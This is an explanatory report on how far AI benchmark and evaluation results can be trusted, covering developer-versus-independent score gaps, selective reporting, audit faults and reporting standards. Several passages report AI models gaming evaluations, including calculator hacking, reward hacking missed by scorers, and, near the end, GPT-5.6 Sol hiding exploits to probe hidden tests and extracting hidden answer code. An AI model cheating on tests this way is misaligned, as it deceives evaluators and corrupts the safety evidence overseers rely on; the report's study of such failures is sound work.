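The result is also limited to models from mid-2025, mainly the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the trial. The paper came out six months after the trial ended, whereas an evaluator can run a benchmark within days of a model's release. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice.

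### What a test can support without exact prediction

Sceptics think test results are a poor guide to behaviour outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, argued that tests become less accurate as their subject grows from a single model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents, because each stage adds sources of variation. The WildChat forecasts had large errors for work with tools, which fits this view.

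Mallen does not dismiss tests altogether. He also told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce called evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety.

A test can show that a capability exists without predicting how often anyone will use it. AISI's Zero Energy runs showed that two models could take over one hardened network from their starting position, and that remains true regardless of later evidence about real attacks. A failed run is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the model might have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget.

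Repeated tests can also show a trend even if every score is too high, as long as the scores are too high by about the same amount each time. Evaluators have to check this from time to time by comparing scores with real outcomes, as METR did with the maintainers.

A decision to take precautions requires even less precision. Suppose an unnecessary precaution costs C and a missed danger costs L. If p is the probability that the danger is real and the precaution would prevent it, taking the precaution is worthwhile when

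p > C / (C + L)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the precaution is justified when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. An evaluator who estimates that probability at 30% when it should be 10% still recommends the correct action, because both figures are above the threshold.

This defence fails when the forecast and the real rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If OpenAI had required a fix for any misbehaviour above 10 cases per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed with its forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking, despite a real rate of 35.2. Monitoring after release can catch such misses, and OpenAI now checks for signs of misalignment in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. However, monitoring detects misbehaviour only once it has begun, which may be too late if the action is irreversible.

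## How published scores compare with independent ones

Developers usually announce a new model with their own test results. If an outsider runs the same benchmark and gets a lower score, the developer may have exaggerated, but the two may also have tested different versions of the model or used different settings. Most results, however, have no second score to compare them with. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a benchmark.

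### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for one model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
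| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences was larger than Epoch AI's standard error, so none was significant. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores closely match its own and that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence of majority voting, a way to raise a score by asking the model each question many times and counting only its most common answer.

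The data support this conclusion less well than they seem to. Mistral did not report a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's result that Mistral had endorsed. That leaves seven self-reported scores, and six of them are higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If self-reported scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of seven would be above about 6% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

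The test is also unlikely to detect a small inflation in any single model's score. The standard error is 2.7 points, so a difference has to exceed 5.3 points to be significant. If a developer inflated its score by 3 points, the test would miss it about 80% of the time.

A more basic problem is that Epoch AI's standard error is the wrong measure for comparing its scores with the developers'. It includes variation from the choice of questions, but both used the same questions, so their scores can differ only because of randomness in the model's answers and differences in set-up.

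The seven differences fit this explanation. Errors of 2 to 3 points would give the differences a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, but it is only 1.0. Using that observed spread, the standard error of the average difference is 1.0/√7, or 0.38 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.1 points. By this estimate, developers' scores are slightly higher than Epoch AI's, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

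Seven models is a very small sample, and an analysis chosen after seeing the data deserves less trust than one planned in advance. Even if the difference is real, it may exist because developers know which prompts suit their own models. A one-point difference on GPQA Diamond would rarely change a safety claim. The data are fairly good evidence against large exaggeration on this benchmark, but they don't rule out smaller exaggeration.

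### A wider comparison finds a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project from the AI safety research fellowship programme SPAR, covers many more benchmarks. It compares self-reported scores with outsiders' scores for the same model and benchmark, using 194 verified pairs from 15 benchmarks. The self-reported scores are 5.0 points higher on average, and SPAR gives a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6.

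If the pairs are independent, that interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Many self-reported scores must therefore be far more than 5 points above the outsider's score, and many others must be below it. The distribution also has a long tail of large positive gaps, so the typical gap is probably smaller than the average.

SPAR's *How We Built This* explains how the project matches scores from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures. These sources use different names for the same model, such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "gpt-5-high", so a language model sorts the names into groups. The project then checks whether both scores in a pair come from the same model version, benchmark version and set-up. Where a source doesn't describe its set-up, a language model judges whether the set-ups match.

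The project's own audit found 27 problems with its method. The serious ones include a bias towards reasoning versions of models, rough conversions of scores to a common scale and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. Only one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, verified the matches. If a match paired a developer's score at high reasoning effort with an independent score at low effort, the gap would reflect the effort setting, not exaggeration.

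The project's website is also inconsistent. It presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical, although the average gap it reports is 5.0 points. For the difference between American and Chinese developers, it gives a p-value of 0.29 on one page and 0.13 on another. Neither is significant, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the two groups overstate their scores by similar amounts, but anyone who wants to rely on the 5.0-point average should recalculate it first.

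The choice of benchmarks could explain much of the difference between Donahue's 5.0 points and the 1.1 points in Epoch AI's data. Settings affect scores much less on GPQA Diamond than on programming tests. On programming tests, the harness alone can change a score by more than ten points, and a developer will naturally use a harness that suits its model.

Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement for a model. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these cases (52%). In a broader count of results from more than one party, only 7.2% differed by that much. The 5% threshold does not account for chance error, and neither figure shows whether the developer's score was higher.

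Missing settings often make it impossible to explain a gap between a developer's score and an independent one. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature and the limit on response length, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.

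An outsider who knows the developer's set-up can split the gap into two parts:

published score − standard score = (published score − rerun) + (rerun − standard score)

An outside evaluator can test a model with the developer's settings (the rerun) and with the evaluator's usual settings (the standard score). Suppose a developer publishes 70%, the rerun gives 68% and the standard score is 60%. Of the ten-point gap between the published and standard scores, eight points come from the difference in settings, and the other two need another explanation, such as chance or exaggeration. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes extending third-party testing to every benchmark score in a model release. It points out that the scores Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis produce after a release are not the most cited.

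### When the two sides tested different systems

In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, claimed that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use a great deal of computing power on each answer. The next-best model scored about 2%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's own test gave a score of about 10%, a result that Crouse (2025) dates to 18 April in *OpenAI’s o3*.

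Chance can't explain the gap between OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch AI's 10%. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. On tests of those sizes, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, and the gap is about four times that. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, or that the two sets of problems might differ. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, found that the public version was a different model.

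Chen's claim may therefore have been true of the system OpenAI tested, but it was wrong about the product customers got four months later. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, but people remembered the 25%. The higher score is more relevant to safety claims about what OpenAI itself could do with o3, and the lower one to claims about what an ordinary user could do.

OpenAI changed several scores around the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement, which OpenAI published, withdrew and republished that afternoon.

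| Test and model | First version | After republication | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

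Hallucination means stating false information as fact, so a lower rate is better. Some changes made Astra look better, at least briefly, but others helped its competitors, so there is no clear pattern of favouring Astra. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%.

The differences in FrontierMath scores probably amount to only a few problems. All the scores, including Astra's unchanged 97.6%, match whole numbers of problems out of 41. If the test had 41 problems, Claude Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points means it solved 32 problems instead of 36, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed by one problem. On a test this small, a different run or harness can easily change a score by that much.

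OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. OpenAI considered changing its ExploitBench score from 11.5% back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. As with o3, the developer had more than one version of a model to test, and the choice between them roughly doubled the score.

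Outsiders had little information for judging the hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can calculate a standard error or tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is larger than chance alone would produce. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores changed in the last hours before a launch, but he wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise a figure.

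Meta faced a more serious accusation in 2025, when critics claimed that its published Llama 4 scores came from an internal version instead of the public one. Meta denied this, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap of the eight models in Epoch AI's comparison, but that gap of 2.8 points would not have exposed the problem, since a developer can report one benchmark fairly and another misleadingly.

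### Which results developers choose to show

Even if every published score is accurate, the choice of which scores to publish can mislead. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of a single model. The most popular benchmark, a mathematics test named AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%.

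Readers who want to compare two developers' models often find few scores in common. Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning, and one xAI announcement put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created.

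None of this proves that developers hide bad results. A benchmark may appear only once because it is new or because it tests something that only one model does, such as editing video. Baack and colleagues also excluded model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers often report more tests. Their data cover only the results developers chose to highlight, so the size of any bias is unknown.

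Developers can make a model look better than an equally good rival by choosing which benchmark results to publish. Suppose a developer runs both models on 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores on each has a standard error of 2.5 points, about the figure for two models tested on the same GPQA Diamond questions. The new model will score higher on about half of the benchmarks by chance. If the developer publishes only the five results with the largest leads, the expected average lead is 3.0 points. An independent check would confirm all five scores, because the error lies in the choice of benchmarks.

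*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of the reports, developers copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. They reran the rivals under a single set-up in only eight. Copying can be unavoidable if a developer has no access to a rival's model. But if a developer tunes the harness for its own model and copies a rival's score from a test with a plainer one, readers can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the set-ups. Only eight of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

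### The best of several attempts

Developers can also test several versions of a model, or one version with several prompts, on a single benchmark and publish the highest score. That score is likely to reflect luck as well as ability, so it is too high on average.

If n versions are equally good and chance error has a standard deviation of σ, then

expected inflation = σ × cₙ

where cₙ is the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten versions, cₙ is 1.54. With a chance error of 2 points, the best of ten equal versions scores 3.1 points too high on average.

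| Versions tested | cₙ | Expected inflation with a chance error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

The first few extra versions inflate the score the most. Going from one version to five adds 2.3 points, but going from 20 to 50 adds less than one. The formula's chance error includes only error that differs between versions, so if every version answers the same questions, it excludes luck in the choice of questions.

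Testing several versions is a normal part of development, and the winner may really be better. If the versions' true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 point and the chance error is still 2 points, the highest scorer of ten will score about 3.4 points above the average version, but only 0.7 points of that lead will be real. The developer can correct this with little extra work by testing the winner again with fresh runs (and fresh questions if the claim is about general ability) and publishing only the second result. A leaderboard that lets developers try out unreleased versions in private can do the same by discarding the private results and scoring the released version from scratch.

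*One prompt is not enough* (2026) measured this kind of inflation for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. For each model and task, the study tested a range of plausible prompts and compared the results with the developer's reported score. Most models' reported scores were above the median of those results. The study calls this prompt hacking but notes that it may not be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. Embedding models don't hold conversations or take actions, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots and agents.

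Astra's announcement disclosed that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from several effort levels. Models usually do better when they reason for longer, so most of the difference between levels is probably real. But when two levels perform about equally well, taking the higher score slightly inflates the result through luck. This is noticeable on the FrontierMath test, where each problem is worth 2.4 points.

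### Academic papers that test outdated models

Researchers outside the AI companies often make the opposite mistake. They test an old or cheap model, find that it does badly and draw a conclusion about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched a database of academic papers for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT" and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming.

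For 12,668 of these papers, Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap on Epoch AI's capability index:

gap = index of the best model available at the time of the test − index of the best model the paper tested

The study found a median gap of 10.45 points, which grew by about 4 points a year. It put the usual step between major model generations at about 12 points, so the typical paper was almost a generation behind. After correcting for classification errors, the study estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

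The size of the gap depends heavily on when each test took place, and most papers don't give a date. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of 4,757 papers and found a test date in only 18.4%. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, less than a third of a generation.

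There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. Many tests may have taken place more than 180 days before publication, when the best available model was weaker and the true gap was smaller, which would mean that 10.45 is too high. Or researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful to use recent models, which would mean that 3.52 is too low for papers in general. The evidence supports the direction of the result well but does not establish its size.

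The median gap is also uncertain because many papers identify the tested model only as "ChatGPT", which has run on many different models. The main analysis treats this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and weak one. A more generous reading that accounts for each paper's date lowers the median gap to 9.0 points. The search also missed about 40% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where Gringras and Salahshoor checked its coverage, though the missed papers were mostly similar to those it found.

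A paper that tested an older model can still be right, because a newer model might fail the same tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests to find out. They also set a demanding standard by comparing the models in each paper with the best one on the market, which many hospitals and schools may not use. A test of a 2024 model is the right evidence for a claim about the tools doctors had in 2024.

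The mistake matters most for claims about what AI can't do. If a paper from 2026 reports that GPT-4o mini could not help a novice plan a cyberattack, the result supports a claim only about that model. But a policymaker who reads in the abstract that "language models" can't do this may feel reassured about models the study didn't test. Unreported settings can also mislead readers. Of the papers that tested models able to reason before answering, only 21.2% stated in their full text whether reasoning was switched on, so readers often can't tell whether the researchers tested a model near its full strength.

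## How benchmarks and evaluation reports are audited

Auditors of benchmarks and evaluation reports check whether a published score supports the claim people base on it. They use five main methods, each of which requires different material from whoever ran the test.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert re-marking | The items and the answer key | Wrong answers, ambiguous questions, unfair tests | Leaked answers, software faults |
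| Rerunning from released code | The code, its settings and access to the model | Unreported settings, faults in a single run | Faults in the code, because both runs share them |
| Rescoring stored outputs | Every response the model gave | Misread answers, ambiguous metrics, biased judges | Faults that changed the responses themselves |
| Reading transcripts | The full record of each run | Shortcuts, refusals, broken tools | Evaluation awareness that the model does not write down |
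| Altering items | The items and a working evaluation pipeline | Scores that depend on layout or ignore meaning | Whether the score predicts real use |

In expert re-marking, several specialists judge each item separately and then settle their disagreements. If an auditor re-marks 50 random items and finds no errors, the benchmark's true error rate could still be 6%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Specialists also disagree, as OpenAI's two counts of broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks showed, and they overlook mistakes, as FrontierMath's first reviewers did.

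An auditor can rerun the released code on the same model and compare the results item by item. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks. On one benchmark, the data software had changed the order of the rows, so their run used different examples from the official run even though both followed the same recipe. On another, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty responses, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real responses with low scores. On a third, about 8% of the item scores differed, which is consistent with ordinary randomness.

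Rerunning a benchmark with its original code reproduces any faults in that code. For example, anyone who runs RedSage-Bench's original software on Qwen3.6 will get 0.0% again, because the same stop sequence will cut off the model's answers.

Rescoring is cheaper because the auditor applies a new scorer to saved responses. It can show that two results with the same name measure different things. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

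perplexity = e^(total prediction error / number of units)

Some software computes perplexity per token and some computes it per word. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text, while the older OPT-6.7B has 10.86 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word, even though the predictions are the same.

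*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends reading transcripts of failed and unusual runs in particular and sorting the problems into categories. Auditors who concentrate on failures will miss successful reward hacking, because the scorer records it as a success. When there are too many transcripts to read, a language model can scan them, but people need to check a sample of its classifications. For example, if a model cheats in 2% of runs, and the scanner flags 80% of those runs and 5% of the honest ones, about three quarters of the flags will be false alarms.

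An auditor who alters items makes some changes that should not affect the score and others that should. Renaming the answer options from letters to numbers is a surface change. Replacing a hateful sentence with a friendly one is a change of substance, which should reverse the right answer in a test of recognising toxic text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, compare the two with a ratio:

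ratio = D(substance) / max( D(format), D(rewording), 0.01 )

D is the average size of the change in an item's score, and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 means the score responds more to substance than to surface. But D doesn't include the direction of the change, so a model that switched from right answers to wrong ones could also get a high ratio.

### How audits go wrong

Li and colleagues used this method on 200 items from each of five safety benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ, ToxiGen, CrowS-Pairs and XSTest. They tested two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and recorded the faults in their own audit. They focused on silent faults, which leave no sign in the published numbers, and found five types.

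On TruthfulQA and BBQ, the code that renamed the answer options changed a field that the scoring program did not read, so the model always got the original question. A check on an older part of the software had suggested that at most 1.8% of the changes failed to reach the model. An auditor who trusted that check would have concluded that renaming the options had no effect on the models.

The software that extracted answers was also faulty. It could read only 44% of Qwen's responses to TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong. When a new layout changed the style of the responses, the score mostly reflected how many the software could read.

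The third type is a scorer that does not measure what the benchmark intends. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the software treated the more stereotyped one as correct. Mistral's score of 99%, which looked like excellent fairness, therefore meant that it almost always preferred the stereotype. On TruthfulQA, the software listed the right answers first, which rewarded any model that favours early options, and Qwen scored 100% in an early run.

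Li and colleagues introduced the remaining scorer fault while repairing the first problem. Their new ToxiGen scorer compared the probabilities of two verdicts, toxic and non-toxic, but it requested only the 50 most likely tokens. On most items neither verdict was among them, so the scorer assigned both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common label. Surface changes then had no effect, while changes of substance had an apparent effect of 0.2. The formula gives a ratio of 0.2/0.01, or 20, which would look like an excellent result. The team noticed the fault only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

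The fourth type concerns confidence intervals. The older software resampled altered items separately from their originals instead of keeping each pair together, which made the intervals unreliable. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from a model outside the main study, and there is no direct comparison of results before and after the repair.

The last type is a mistake of interpretation. BBQ is designed so that a fair model gives the same answer when the auditor swaps one demographic group for another. Qwen's score did not change, which could mean the model is fair or the benchmark is insensitive. Qwen also scored only 34% on questions with three options, so it may have been choosing answers with little regard to the question.

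Li and colleagues then classified the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and none reached "confirmatory" status. Three were ineligible for this analysis, three relied on scorers the team had not validated, two failed a numerical check and two were exploratory.

By design, no combination in the study could have qualified as confirmatory, whatever the data showed. Confirmatory status required six checks, two of which Li and colleagues had proposed but not implemented: stating whether a benchmark's score should move, and inspecting and testing the scorer after every repair. Both TruthfulQA results passed every check the team had implemented, with ratios of 13.0 and 8.3 and confidence intervals entirely above 1. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the absence of confirmatory results is therefore not evidence against the five benchmarks.

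The study shows that such faults occur in practice, but one team's experience with two models can't show how common they are. It is still a good reason to distrust an audit that publishes only its final figures.

### What a report needs to contain

An outsider auditing a result needs to know what claim the test was meant to support, which items it used, which model and testing software the evaluator used, and how that software scored the responses. The report should also state the number of runs, any exclusions and the uncertainty in the result. If a report doesn't name the software, readers may be unable to explain why its score differs from another. Batzner and colleagues cite a case in which different testing software produced scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the knowledge test MMLU.

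An evaluation report needs to include the date of the test because a company can change which model a name refers to. It also needs to identify the exact version of the test environment with a digest, a fingerprint computed from the environment's contents. A version label is not enough, because the environment's owner can later attach it to different software.

For audits, Li and colleagues propose publishing a log of every fault. Each entry would record how the team found the fault, which results it affected, the wrong number a reader would have seen, and how much the correction changed that number. It would also record whether a repair had introduced the fault and whether the fault is still unfixed.

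*What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), contains the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice on evaluation. The table compares this advice with OpenAI's recommendations from May 2026 and the international network's document.

| Recommended content | OpenAI | ISED | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test or claim it supports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
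| Model version and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty in the score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for cheating and evaluation awareness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluator's conflicts of interest | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI's list does not include error bars, and ISED's does not include disclosure of cheating by the model. The network's document omits only one item in the table, conflicts of interest, but its scope is narrower than the other two. It deals mainly with automated tests of capability and does not cover the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents, safeguards and tendencies, and many of the most important safety claims rely on those tests.

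The network built on draft guidance that NIST released in January 2026 for automated benchmark evaluations. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It concentrates on capabilities, and researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test.

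*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a separate NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers standard forms for describing datasets and models. It leaves out whole AI systems because the practice of documenting them is less mature. It therefore does not cover a model's harness or any filters that check its output, although both can change the result of a safety test.

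The network advises evaluators to adjust prompts on 70% to 80% of a benchmark's items and report a score on the rest. This avoids tuning prompts to the test but makes the score less precise. GPQA Diamond would have only 40 to 59 items left for the final score, and the standard error for a model that scores 85% would rise from 2.5 points to about 5. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators can reserve more items for the final test when a benchmark is larger.

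The network also tells evaluators to compare early results with published scores, including the developer's, and investigate large differences. This helps them notice a badly configured model. But an evaluator who looks for faults only when the scores disagree may miss errors that happen to bring its score into line with the developer's. The final score would then be less independent than it appears.

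Because full disclosure isn't always safe, ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, methods for bypassing safeguards and a large share of the test items. They can publish how they built and checked the dataset, and give trusted bodies more detail. Those bodies can then re-mark the items, but the public has to trust their findings.

### What evaluators disclose in practice

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which one to cite.

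In a pilot audit, one rater scored 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The average was 0.38 for the eight papers on agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the four on static benchmarks, which have no harness to describe. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact test environment with a digest.

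The scoring has some problems. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that the harness category lowers the agent average, but the category's mean of 0.44 is higher than the overall agent average of 0.38, which would fall to 0.36 without it. They also gave MBPP, a static programming benchmark, full marks on cost for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero although it reported the same kind of information. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the static average to 0.59, which would narrow the gap with the agent average but not close it.

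The audit covered only 12 papers and used one rater, so it is weak evidence about benchmark papers in general. It also provides little evidence of how developers report results today, because several of the papers are years old and all of them introduce benchmarks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that a low score does not mean the work was careless or the results wrong.

Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on response length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, descriptions of the evaluation plan and its limits were always missing.

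Documentation of the benchmarks was also sparse. The median benchmark had information for three of the 28 fields (10.7%) that Reuel and colleagues looked for. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching descriptive record in the database that supplied much of this information, so the median partly reflects gaps in that database. Similarly, a developer may have published a temperature setting in a PDF that was never added to the collection. These figures are good evidence of what a reader can find in one place, but they probably overstate how much information evaluators have left unpublished.

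### A shared format for results

The run data behind Reuel and colleagues' figures come from Every Eval Ever, the shared format and public database that Batzner and colleagues describe, so the two projects' findings about missing settings are not independent.

Each record in the database describes one evaluation run and has up to five parts:

- who ran the test and where the result came from
- which model they tested and how they accessed it
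- the settings, such as temperature
- the scores, with their scale and any measure of uncertainty
- optionally, the prompt, response and score for every item

The format makes some common misunderstandings less likely. For example, each score has a label showing whether higher or lower is better, since 0.31 may be good on a toxicity test but poor on a programming test. Another label shows whether the developer or an outsider produced the result. Programs convert the output of HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into this format, so evaluators don't have to enter results by hand.

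By May 2026, the database held over 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results had arrived in 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a record includes individual responses, an outsider can rescore them or make a paired comparison of two models without paying for a new run.

If two records disagree, the database keeps both. For example, it shows the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B side by side, with the difference in software visible. Contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record and must publish corrections separately, so readers can see what changed.

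The database accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. In 98% of its entries, the service that ran the model is unknown or missing. Automatic checks can confirm that a record is formatted correctly, but not that its score is accurate. The format works best for text tests of single models, and only partly supports human preference ratings and tests of groups of agents.

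### Whether better reporting makes claims more accurate

The work on these guidelines, audits and databases does not measure whether better reporting makes published claims more accurate. Batzner and colleagues' rerun provides indirect evidence, because item-level records revealed empty responses from Pythia that an average score could have hidden. This shows that detailed records can help people find errors, but not how often people look for them or correct the claims afterwards.

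Comparing well-documented results with poorly documented ones would not show whether better documentation makes results more accurate, because careful teams may both report more and make fewer mistakes. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators record more settings than developers do, but this doesn't show whose scores are more accurate.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by planting known faults in several evaluation pipelines, then giving some reviewers the full record and others only a typical published summary. If the first group found more of the faults without raising more false alarms, better reporting would have helped. Li and colleagues considered planting faults in their own study but decided to record the ones they came across instead, because planting requires knowing in advance which faults to test for.

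A leaderboard could provide evidence from real use. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards accept a standard record with each submission, and they have written short add-ons that let two agent harnesses produce the record automatically. If a leaderboard required the record from a fixed date, researchers could rerun a random sample of submissions from before and after that date. A smaller average error after the change would suggest that the requirement worked, especially if a similar leaderboard without the requirement showed no improvement.

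## How testing institutions work and what their tests add

Outside evaluators can check things that readers of a published report cannot, because developers sometimes give them unreleased models and confidential documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders generally lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Access helps, but the developer decides how much to give and often has a say in what the evaluator may publish.

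### One evaluation from agreement to publication

On 26 June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, done under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers may publish research based on their work, but OpenAI must first approve each publication in writing. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with the tester's results from those models and the contract terms.

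OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. METR used both through an API, which let it send requests to models running on OpenAI's computers. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a METR risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. This access reduced the risk of errors from refusals, unnoticed cheating and a badly configured harness.

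METR's time-horizon evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks. METR does not state in its summary how long it had for this one, so readers can't tell whether a shortage of time affected it.

METR then ran its software tasks. In one, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Such cheating left the time horizon too uncertain to rely on, so METR based its conclusion about the model's danger partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

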